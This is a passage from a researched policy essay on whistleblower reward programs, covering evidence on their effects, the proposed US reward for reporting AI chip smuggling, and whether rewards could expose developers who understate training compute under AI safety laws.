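A suit of this size may deter much less than the large ones did, but it would be worth bringing even if it deterred only a tenth as much. This supports paying a higher percentage in small cases, as the SEC does. Givati's argument for larger rewards where sanctions are low also supports varying the percentage.

Rewards can also lead to excessive enforcement, because relators do not pay all the costs that their suits impose on courts, government lawyers and defendants. Leder-Luis mentions this risk, and his estimate of public costs does not include what innocent companies spend on their defence.

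### Informants' motives and losses

For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 relators about why they had sued and what it had been like. According to Beri and Baker, the most common motives were integrity, justice and altruism. These relators could expect a share of the recovery, so the result suggests that people can still act from moral motives when money is available.

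The interviews can't show what the relators would have done without a reward. Bankhead (2010) reports that the researchers warned that relators might have misremembered events or given answers meant to make a good impression. They also interviewed only relators whose cases the Justice Department took up and won money in. Relators who lost probably had worse experiences.

A reward can also matter to someone whose main motive is moral. It can pay for a lawyer and replace lost income, as it may have done for Thakur once he had decided to report Ranbaxy. So a whistleblower who says "I did it for the patients" may still have needed the reward.

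Some economists worry that payment can weaken moral motives, because an informant who takes money may look greedy instead of principled. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) tested this in a laboratory experiment in which participants could report wrongdoing that benefited a firm at the public's expense. The experiment varied whether reporting earned a reward and whether other people could express approval or disapproval. Rewards increased reporting and did not substantially weaken the influence of other people's judgment. But laboratory participants risk only a little money over an afternoon, and their careers are not at stake.

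Estimates of how much whistleblowing harms careers vary. Dyck and colleagues had only 17 named employees in their sample, 82 percent of whom said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Dey and colleagues used many more court documents, in which relators alleged that their employers had dismissed them in more than a third of cases and harassed them in about 16 percent, while 21 percent reported no retaliation.

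Dey and colleagues also compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs. They inferred income from the neighbourhoods where people lived, and estimated that whistleblowers earned up to $6,500 a year less, even ten years after filing. A loss of that size over 20 years, discounted at 5 percent, is worth about $81,000. The researchers put the expected award at about $140,000 and concluded that it seems to cover the financial loss.

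This conclusion is too optimistic for most individual relators. Fewer than 30 percent of the suits in the sample settled, so most relators bore the losses and received nothing. Neighbourhood income may also understate the loss, because somebody who takes a worse job doesn't necessarily move house. But of the 89 whistleblowers whose careers the researchers could follow through a networking site, 52 percent described their next job as at least as good as the old one. Some whistleblowers suffer lasting ruin, but most do not seem to.

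### False tips

Opponents argue that rewards encourage employees to make accusations in the hope of payment. Mondaq's *New Whistleblower Rules Encourage a Nation of Paid Informants* raises the wider concern that money distorts what people report and what the authorities pursue.

The failure rate offers some support for this. Only 35.7 percent of the 3,269 health care suits in Leder-Luis's data had recovered any money. The number that settled stayed at about 75 a year after 1995, while the number that relators or judges dropped kept growing. On these figures, more filings did not produce more successes, although total settlements rose from $80.6 million in 1995 to more than $4 billion in 2012.

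A suit can fail even if its allegations are true, for example because the relator lacked documents or the case cost more than it was worth. Dyck and colleagues looked for abuse another way, by comparing the proportion of shareholder suits that judges dismissed or companies settled cheaply across industries. The proportion was lower in health care, where rewards are most available, than in other industries. This is only an indirect measure, because shareholder suits are filed by investors rather than whistleblowers.

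Program design probably matters more than the existence of a reward. Casey and Niblett's *Noise Reduction* uses a formal model to examine how qui tam suits can screen out poor information better than an agency-run program. A relator with a weak case has a reason not to sue, because suing means finding a lawyer and going to court. Sending a tip takes almost no money or effort, as the SEC's two heaviest filers showed. But the expense of a lawsuit can also keep out an honest employee who can't find a lawyer.

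### Delay

A percentage award can tempt employees to delay reporting fraud. An employee who expects 20 percent of the recovery earns more if the fraud grows from $10 million to $30 million before anybody reports it. But waiting is risky, because a colleague may report first or the company may destroy the evidence.

Scheetz and Wall had office workers and managers consider frauds above and below the threshold for an SEC award. Knowing about the Dodd-Frank program appeared to make them more inclined to delay reporting. In follow-up interviews, participants seemed unsure whether the award depended on the size of the fraud or the size of the sanction, even with the rule in front of them. Someone who wrongly believes that the fraud must exceed $1 million has a reason to wait until it does. Explaining the rule more clearly could prevent some of this delay.

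The experiment measured what people said they would do, and real employees may behave differently. Still, it identifies a real drawback, which the SEC's smaller awards for delayed reports and the first-to-file bar in qui tam suits can limit.

### Internal reporting

Companies often say rewards lead employees to bypass the compliance staff who could have fixed the problem. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) would limit a relator's award to 10 percent if they had not first used the company's internal reporting system. It would also cap every award at $15 million, which the group says would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases over 25 years. That calculation assumes relators would have brought the same cases for much less money.

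*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), an early version of the study by Dey and colleagues, reported that relators had raised the matter internally in only half of the cases. This seemed to support the concern about internal reporting, but employees were less likely to report internally at badly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Many who went straight to the authorities may have been right to expect such a response from their employer.

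The published study found no fall in the proportion of relators who had reported internally first when rewards were larger. Relators said that most companies ignored them, 10 percent tried to cover up the problem and only 6 percent opened an internal investigation.

These figures exclude cases in which a manager corrected a false record after an employee complained, because there is usually no lawsuit for a researcher to find. Dey and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe such complaints, so rewards might still discourage some of them. Requiring every employee to report internally first would be a poor remedy, since it would also warn people like the senior engineers on the *Caribbean Princess*. The SEC's larger awards for internal reporting encourage it without requiring it.

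### Britain's change of course

British financial regulators rejected the American model. In July 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority told Parliament that there was no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They added that American programs paid only a few informants and were costly to administer.

The regulators' statement about the evidence was too strong even then, because Dyck and colleagues had already published their comparison of health care with other industries. But the regulators had reason to be cautious, since that comparison included few cases and the studies of the three court rulings and of accounting fraud under Dodd-Frank came years later.

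Nyreröd and Spagnolo replied to objections of this kind in *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* (2021). They argued that several claims in the European debate, including some by official bodies, had no empirical support or contradicted the available research. The European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers does not require member states to offer rewards.

Britain has since expanded rewards in some areas. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority raised its maximum payment for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. In November 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, began offering informants 15 to 30 percent of the tax it collects when their information leads it to recover at least £1.5 million. The American tax program pays the same percentages. An employee who reports a false emissions test or an invented drug result would earn nothing under either British scheme unless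 the fraud also involved a cartel or unpaid tax.

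## The proposed reward for reporting AI chip smuggling

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill before the US Congress, would apply the SEC's whistleblower reward design to export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may leave the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these rules. Since 2022 they have restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run large AI models. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the bill (S. 1473) in April 2025, and Representative Thomas Kean introduced a House version (H.R. 6322) later that year.

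### The records behind a chip sale

BIS depends largely on documents to learn where chips go. In an *export declaration*, the exporter tells the government what goods it is shipping, their value, and the destination country and recipient. If the sale needs a licence, the exporter's *licence application* must also identify the end user and the intended use. For both documents, the exporter may have to rely on a *buyer's statement* about who will use the chips and where, which usually includes a promise not to pass them on.

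In early 2025, after an anonymous tip, authorities in Singapore arrested three men suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million to China. Prosecutors charged them with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. If the allegation is true, a supplier could have unknowingly repeated the false end user in its own export declaration or licence application. The shipping papers could still have looked correct, because the servers did go to Singapore first.

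A reseller can also use a real business as cover. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) mentions a report that servers containing nearly 9,000 Nvidia H100 chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Drug companies use AI, so a licensing officer might not find such a buyer odd. A reseller who expects an inspection could keep some servers running at the declared address until the inspector leaves.

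It is often hard to prove that an exporter knew its chips would be sent on. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation, and according to Grunewald, BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose even civil penalties without evidence of knowledge. Customs records can show that chips moved on from Malaysia, but proving that the seller expected this takes a message or a witness, and employees are well placed to supply both.

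### How an outside firm found Huawei's chips

The largest known violation came to light without an informant. The Chinese company Huawei used front companies to get around US sanctions and obtain more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organization that supports the bill. Dies are the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, and Huawei obtained enough for more than a million of its Ascend 910C AI processors.

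TechInsights, an independent research firm, took apart a Huawei chip and found that it appeared to come from TSMC. The firm told TSMC, which reported the violation to US authorities, but by then millions of dies had gone to China.

The front companies could falsify their orders but could not alter the chip itself, so taking it apart served as a second measurement, much like the road tests that exposed Volkswagen. However, TechInsights could examine the chip only after Huawei had it, and the examination could not show who had known about the scheme. The method is also of little use against the smuggling of Nvidia chips, because investigators already know who made them and need to find out which reseller sold them on and by what route.

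IAPS argues that the discovery could have earned a reward of $300 million, because TSMC may face a fine of $1 billion. That figure assumes the highest reward percentage and that BIS collects the full fine. IAPS also overlooks two conditions in the bill. Only individuals can qualify, so TechInsights itself could not, and the information must not have reached the government from another source. TechInsights went to TSMC first, and TSMC then told the authorities. An employee who had reported the front companies' orders to BIS while TSMC was still filling them would have had a much better claim.

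### What the Senate passed

The U.S. Senate passed an amended *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026. Awards in a case would total 10 to 30 percent of the fine that the government collects. Only the House version sets a minimum fine of $1 million, as in the SEC program, although many descriptions of the bill mention one. Under the Senate text, the Commerce Secretary "may" pay an award, where the House version has "shall". The Senate's wording is therefore worse for informants than the tax program, in which awards are mandatory. The Senate text also has no procedure for appealing a refusal.

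Foreigners can qualify for an award, but federal employees acting within their duties and anyone on the US government's main lists of sanctioned or restricted persons cannot. Compliance staff and internal auditors, who often handle export records, generally can't earn an award from what they learn in those jobs. They become eligible 120 days after reporting the matter internally, or sooner if they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation or that reporting is necessary to prevent significant financial harm.

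Informants can report anonymously, including through a lawyer, but may have to identify themselves to receive an award. To qualify for one, they must submit their information under penalty of perjury. The Secretary can bar people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible.

BIS would have 120 days after enactment to set up the program and a secure website for reports. It would have 60 days to decide whether each report is credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), also required BIS to finish most investigations within 180 days and update informants every 30 days. The Senate relaxed both requirements, though Warner's announcement still promised monthly updates (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026)).

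The table compares the Senate text with the House version as Kean offered it in June 2026, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | Senate text, May 2026 | Kean's text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Award | Secretary may pay | Secretary must pay if the fine exceeds $1 million |
| Length of investigation | "Reasonable" | "Reasonable" |
| Updates to informants | At least every 90 days | Within 60 days, then at least every 180 days |
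| Employees who report only to their employer | No express protection | Protected |
| Ban on impeding reports to the government | No | Yes |
| Money kept in the fund each year | Estimated cost of outstanding awards | $100 million, or the cost of pending awards if greater |

An employee who suffers retaliation could sue in federal court for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. But the Senate text prohibits retaliation against a "whistleblower" for reporting to an employer, then defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Secretary. Paul Somers lost his suit against Digital Realty because the law he sued under had the same flaw. A court could well conclude that an export clerk who told only her manager has no protection. Kean's text avoids this problem by protecting employees whether or not they have contacted the government.

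Both texts cover reports about chips that are about to leave the country and list forfeiture among the outcomes that the program should reward, but they calculate awards only from fines. If a tip let agents seize a shipment at the port and no fine followed, the informant would apparently receive nothing, even though the tip had stopped the smuggling.

### The bill's prospects

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Kean's bill 43 to 1 on April 22, 2026 (the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). When the Senate's version arrived in May, the House held it for possible action instead of sending it to a committee (wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*).

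On June 18 Kean offered the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill. E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments* reports that the House Rules Committee allowed the House to consider more than 300 amendments and blocked hundreds of others. The House passed its defence bill in July.

The Senate's defence bill contained three other measures on chips, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over chip exports, the Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on December 3 to include all three in the final package.

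The whistleblower bill was not one of the three. Congressional leaders had not yet published the final package, so the bill could still have been included, but by early December there was no sign that the House had passed either version. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027 lapses, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### The case for a reward

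Supporters argue mainly that BIS lacks information. IAPS estimates that smugglers have probably brought hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips into China. The estimate is uncertain, but Grunewald cites three cases from 2024 in which nearly 10,000 H100s, worth about $230 million, reached China. Procurement records, warehouse visits and interviews with smugglers support these reports. Staff at exporters, server makers, resellers and data centers could know about such deals long before BIS does.

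The awards could be large because BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice a transaction's value. The maximum penalty for a $100 million shipment would be $200 million, and an informant could receive $20 million to $60 million of it. Supporters say the program would pay for itself.

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network already rewards tips about money laundering and sanctions violations, and BIS has encouraged people who know of export violations to report them there. But IAPS explains that an award requires action by the Treasury or the Justice Department, so a civil penalty from BIS alone does not qualify. An informant who reports a reseller's false end-user statement can therefore currently receive nothing if the case has no link to money laundering or sanctions evasion.

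This case for a reward program comes largely from IAPS, where Grunewald is a researcher, although other policy groups and the US-China Commission, which advises Congress, have also recommended one. The Singapore arrests are weaker support than IAPS suggests. It cites the tip as evidence that insiders are willing to come forward, but the anonymous informant may have been a competitor, and reported without any prospect of an American award. Under the bill, the informant would earn an award only if BIS fined somebody, so a fine imposed by a Singapore court would not count.

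### Whether BIS could act on the tips

In June 2025 a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald. The region includes Singapore and Malaysia, where many of the suspected resellers are. The bureau's budget was $191 million, and IAPS reports a 23 percent increase for fiscal 2026, which would bring it to about $235 million. The committee that approved Kean's bill also approved one to station more officers abroad.

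IAPS answers that informants would supply better leads as well as more of them. A good tip saves work, as Keays's photographs did in the Princess case, but BIS would have to find it among the others. If BIS received a tenth as many tips as the SEC, it would have to make a decision on about 2,700 a year, or about 440 in every 60-day period. The Senate text no longer limits how long BIS can take after that decision, so BIS could meet every deadline and still leave an informant waiting for years.

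The fund may not help much at first, because under the U.S. Senate's text it would receive only fines from cases that began with or depended on an informant, and there would be no such fines on the first day. BIS would have to pay the early costs from its ordinary budget. Supporters suggest that BIS's existing penalties, a median of $29 million a year since fiscal 2011, could finance the program's start, but the fund would not receive those penalties. At the end of each year, any money the fund did not need for expenses and outstanding awards would go to the Treasury.

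Once BIS had paid all outstanding awards, it could spend the fund's money on export enforcement in general, which would give it a financial reason to seek larger fines. IAPS recommends limiting the fund to awards and the program's costs.

### Shell companies and informants abroad

Grunewald considers foreign resellers the most serious difficulty. A small company in Singapore or Malaysia may have no property in the United States, and collecting from it may depend on a foreign government with other priorities. It may also have very little money. Suppose BIS imposed the maximum penalty on a reseller for a $390 million diversion:

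2 × $390 million = $780 million

If BIS collected the full amount, an informant's share would be $78 million to $234 million. But if BIS could collect only $1 million before the reseller closed, the award would be $100,000 to $300,000. For a shell company, the amount used to calculate the award can be close to zero, no matter how large the fraud is.

Supporters reply that many of the companies involved are large and have a presence in the United States. That is true of the big server makers, and TSMC does enough business there that the government could collect a fine from it. The reward is therefore likely to work best for employees of established manufacturers and distributors who know that a customer's story is false. It offers much less to a reseller's bookkeeper, who may be the only person able to prove where the chips went.

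The bookkeeper also takes the greater risk. A US court can order an American distributor to rehire a whistleblower, but it has little power over a reseller with no American business. An employee in China who sends an employer's records to the US government could face prosecution there. The bill requires Commerce officials to keep informants' identities confidential, but it lets them share the information with foreign law enforcement under whatever assurances the Secretary considers appropriate. It also lets them disclose it to the accused company when a public proceeding requires it.

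### Sales that become lawful

An award also depends on the sale being illegal, and US policy on which sales are legal has changed quickly. In January 2026 the Trump administration began to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more advanced chip than the H100. The conditions include third-party review and limits tied to sales to American customers, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). The Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records described by Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Not all of these chips necessarily arrived, and Nvidia later stopped selling the H200 to China.

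A buyer who can get a licence has less reason to smuggle. But licence conditions create new records that people could falsify, such as the sales figures used to enforce a limit or a customer's account of its intended use. An employee who exposed a false record would still need BIS to treat it as a violation worth a fine. BIS might not do so under an administration that wants the sales to go ahead, just as the SEC's current leadership has lost interest in missing business messages. The AI Overwatch Act would push policy towards restricting sales, so the rules could change while an informant is still collecting evidence.

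### What the bill leaves out

The whistleblower bill covers violations of export law, which concern where chips go and who receives or uses them. The Chip Security Act could give the government a second way to check where chips are. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, said it aims to tag exported chips so that the government can tell which country they are in. If the tags worked, BIS would need fewer informants to find missing chips, though it might still need them to prove who had lied.

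Neither an informant's shipping documents nor a location tag would show what a developer had trained on the chips, because the same servers in a lawful data center could train a small model or a very large one. A developer that bought its chips legally and then understated its training compute would not break any export rule, so an employee who reported it could not earn an award under this bill.

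## Whether rewards could expose falsified AI training and compute records

Unlike export rules, AI safety laws in the European Union and California can apply to what a developer trains on its chips, and a similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three give the heaviest duties to developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer just over a threshold therefore has a reason to report a lower number. As of December 2026, none of these laws pays people who expose false numbers.

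### Duties above the thresholds

The EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used in training, and to give it to the European AI Office on request. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, the Act's safety requirements apply above that level unless the AI Office grants a waiver. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for answering an information request with false or misleading figures.

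California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Developers above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. They don't routinely file a compute total, so a developer that understated a model's compute to stay below the threshold would usually fail to publish required documents rather than file a false one. Its internal calculation would become a false regulatory record only if the state asked for it and relied on it.

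The benefit of lying also depends on what else the developer has trained. If one of its models is already over the threshold, the developer needs a safety framework anyway, so hiding a second model only lets it avoid the duties attached to that second model.

California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. New York's RAISE Act is much like the California law, but it will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

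| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Compute total | In technical documentation, for the AI Office on request | No routine filing | As in California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if greater | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
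| Protection from retaliation | Workers with contracts under EU law | Employees in California | New York's general whistleblower law |
| Reward | None | None | None |

Congress could replace the state laws with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would bring the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and require developers to submit to review by independent organizations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An outside reviewer with access to a developer's logs could recount the compute, which would reduce the need for tips.

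### Protection without payment

SB 53 gives special protection to employees who assess or manage risk, but California's older labour code offers the protection most relevant to compute. It covers any employee in the state who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of state or federal law to a government agency or a superior. An engineer who knows that a model passed 10^26 FLOP, and sees that the company has not published the required documents, could well be protected for reporting it.

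Workers whose contracts come under EU law can claim protection for reports of AI Act violations made since August 2, 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. The AI Office opened an online reporting tool before that date. The EU's whistleblower directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months, according to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026). The SEC has no such deadlines for responding to informants.

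Most people who build frontier models work in California, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The California code protects reports of violations of federal, state and local law, but not of the EU AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco who tells the AI Office about a false compute total filed under the Act may therefore have less protection than a colleague in Paris. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have promised not to retaliate against anyone who reports systemic risks to the authorities. However, Meta declined to sign, and it is unclear whether an American employee could enforce the promise in court.

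The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors throughout the United States. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, emphasize that it would cover reports of "substantial and specific" dangers even when the employer has broken no law, and that employees could not sign these rights away. The bill would also cover reports of violations of federal law on AI. But a developer that hides a model from California's regulators violates state law, so the employee would probably have to argue that the concealment itself created a specific danger. This would be harder to argue about a falsified compute figure than about a model that helps people build weapons.

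In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill itself, which contains no reward, by unanimous consent. It was still pending on November 5 (Legal 500, 2026, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*). Like the chip bill, it lapses in January if Congress does not pass it.

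### A model 5 percent over the threshold

A worked example shows how little a developer might have to change. Take a hypothetical model with 500 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers that the model uses to process each token, or short piece of text. The developer trains it on 35 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it:

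6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP

This is just over California's threshold. The developer then leaves 8 trillion tokens out of the count, perhaps by treating the last stage of training as a separate experiment:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) = 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP

On paper the model is now below California's threshold, but it is still at eight times the European threshold of 10^25. To get under that, the developer would have to hide almost 32 of the 35 trillion tokens. The false total therefore helps the developer in California but does little for it in the EU, where it could bring a fine without sparing the developer any duties.

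A regulator could check the total against the hardware. Suppose the developer used 30,000 chips for 100 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and that training used 40 percent of that capacity on average. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the chips performed

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 = 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

The two methods agree to within about 1 percent, and both contradict the false total. But the regulator needs three facts about the hardware, and only the developer knows all of them. Purchase records and electricity bills could confirm the number of chips and perhaps the number of days, but the 40 percent utilization figure comes from the developer's own monitoring. If the developer claims 31 percent instead, the same chips and days give 8.0 × 10^25, which is close enough to the false total to make it appear independently confirmed. The developer could also admit to 40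 percent but say that the run ended after 78 days and that the chips ran unrelated experiments for the other 22.

This is mostly a case of omitted data, since the 27 trillion tokens in the count are genuine. The omission would be hard to expose by measuring the finished model, because its behaviour is only a rough guide to how much compute went into it.

### Who could prove it

Several kinds of employee would have part of the evidence.

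| Person | Likely evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | Logs of the number of training steps and the tokens in each step | Which total the company gave the regulator |
| Data engineer | Lists of the text prepared for the run | Whether the model trained on all of it |
| Data center operator | Chip-hours and capacity used by each job | Which jobs belonged to the model |
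| Finance employee | Cloud invoices and internal charges for computing time | How many operations the chips performed |
| Compliance employee | The reported total, earlier drafts and messages about them | Whether the logs show a higher total |

A training engineer could have the best proof of how many tokens were processed in training, since that total is the number of steps multiplied by the tokens in each step. But the engineer may never see what the company reported. The EU documentation is not public, and in California there may be no report. Christopher Keays was in a better position on the *Caribbean Princess* because he could compare the tank with an oil record book that contained his own name.

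The objection that too few people would know is serious here. Many engineers on a large training run could count tokens, but perhaps only a handful of people would know both numbers and why they differ. Publishing the total for every large model would help, because anyone who had worked on the run could then recognize a false figure. If an engineer has the logs and a compliance officer has the messages, a program that can pay both, as the SEC and courts in ship cases can, would work better than the False Claims Act, which has a first-to-file bar. A restriction on awards to compliance staff, like the one in the chip bill, could exclude the person with the best evidence that the company knew the figure was false.

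People outside the company would usually have less evidence of falsified records. A cloud provider could know how many chips the developer rented and for how long. Sayidali and colleagues criticize the current bills for leaving out unpaid researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour. Their criticism is fair for safety problems in general, but these researchers would rarely see a training log.

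### What an award would be worth

For an employee who weighs the expected award against the personal cost, the first difficulty in California is the $1 million cap. Under the SEC's rule that sanctions must exceed $1 million, a single violation of SB 53 could never qualify. Without that rule, an informant with a 10 percent chance of success and a 30 percent share could expect

10% × 30% × $1 million = $30,000

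Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent is equity. The expected award is less than three weeks of that pay. A company might commit several violations by hiding one model, but the total would have to be far higher to make up for a lost career. For someone who risks $5 million, the sanction would need to exceed

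$5 million ÷ (10% × 30%) = $167 million

That is 167 times the maximum penalty. If payment took three years and the employee discounted it at 5 percent a year, the figure would rise to about $193 million.

A cost of $5 million is high but possible. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. An engineer who lost that amount and then earned half of the Anthropic median for almost eleven years would be about $5 million worse off before discounting. Most engineers who left a frontier laboratory could probably find well-paid work sooner. Others could lose much more. Beri and Baker cite a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Foreign employees who lose their jobs may also lose the right to stay in the United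 States, and no award share directly compensates for that.

A European fine could be large enough, since 3 percent of turnover reaches $167 million when turnover is about $5.6 billion. Ganz and Koch write that annual revenue in the AI industry is often above $5 billion. At $5 billion, the maximum fine would be $150 million, and an informant with the same chance and share could expect $4.5 million, slightly less than the $5 million at risk. At a company with $20 billion in turnover, the informant could expect $18 million. These are upper limits, because the Commission can impose much less than the maximum. The calculation is also hypothetical, because the EU would keep the whole fine.

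Raising the informant's share would not solve the problem in California. Even if the state gave the informant the entire $1 million penalty, a 10 percent chance of receiving it would be worth only $100,000. Beri and Baker recommend sanctions that outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law, and awards above 30 percent if the sanctions are too low to attract informants. They also warn that a very generous program could make AI companies more resistant to other rules, such as audits, and suggest starting with a narrower program and expanding it. Starting narrow is politically sensible, but a program tied to $1 million penalties would be so weak that its failure would be little evidence about rewards.

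### Misled investors

An employee might instead look for a second violation in the same facts that an existing program would reward them for reporting. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, observe that AI staff depend on patchy state laws or have to fit their concerns to the SEC's rules.

Some AI developers belong to publicly traded companies, such as Alphabet and Meta. At many other leading laboratories, employees can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, as Sayidali and colleagues explained in August 2026. Securities fraud law also applies to private share sales, so an unlisted company can still face an SEC action that leads to an award. Whether a company is listed matters more for employees' protection from retaliation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes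 that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may cover employees who report securities fraud at publicly traded companies with AI products. Employees of private companies would normally have to report to the SEC first to be protected under Dodd-Frank.

It is harder to show that the false total deceived investors. A developer often has reason to exaggerate to investors and understate to regulators. The SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers that overstated their use of AI, a practice known as AI washing. But if the developer in the example told investors the true figure, 1.05 × 10^26, and gave California the lower one, the SEC would have no investor fraud to punish. The investor documents would be strong evidence that the company knew the truth, but they would be accurate.

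The informant would have a better claim if the company had assured investors that it complied with AI safety laws. The false assurance would also have to be important to those investors. A possible $1 million penalty hardly matters to an investor in a company with billions in revenue, but a possible fine of 3 percent of turnover might matter, and so might a law that could delay the sale of a model.

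### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-known attempt to bring an AI company's conduct to the SEC concerned secrecy, not false records. In May 2024 the press reported that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad confidentiality agreements and promise never to criticize the company, or lose their vested equity. The ban on criticism applied even to facts that were already public.

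OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the provisions. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about the dangers of AI. Lawyers for current and former OpenAI employees also wrote to the SEC. According to LawAI, they argued that the agreements broke securities laws and SEC rules, including Rule 21F-17, which prohibits contracts that fail to exempt reports to the SEC. The rule applies whether or not a company is listed, and the SEC can enforce it without showing that investors lost money or that anyone kept silent.

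The complaint shows how an AI employee could use an SEC rule even when their concern is not about investors. But Sayidali and colleagues attribute OpenAI's retreat to media coverage and write that the law gave Kokotajlo little protection. The potential awards are also modest compared with pay at AI labs. If the SEC imposed an $18 million penalty, as it did on J.P. Morgan Securities, the maximum award would be $5.4 million, and a 10 percent chance of receiving it would have an expected value of $540,000.

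Sweeping confidentiality agreements could still seriously weaken a reward program for compute records. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that such agreements discourage reporting even when courts would not enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. Grassley's bill would make them unenforceable against a whistleblower but would not punish a company for using them. Sayidali and colleagues would add a rule like the SEC's that does, and would state that taking back an employee's equity counts as retaliation. An engineer choosing between vested shares and an uncertain award needs that assurance before reporting.

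### Government contracts

A qui tam suit could pay far more. Fina and Suzor (2025) report in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal 2022 and 2023. In 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. If a false record tainted an entire $200 million contract, triple damages would be $600 million, and a relator would receive $90 million to $150 million if the government joined the case. A 10 percent chance of receiving $90 million has an expected value of $9 million.

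The relator would again have difficulty linking the false record to payment. The Defense Department buys a model for what it can do, and the model in the example works equally well whichever total is in the files. A contract that made payment conditional on compliance with AI safety laws would help the relator. But if officials learned the true total and kept paying, the company could argue, as Merck did about its vaccine, that the falsehood was immaterial. Damages would probably also be much smaller than the contract price, because the government would have received a working product.

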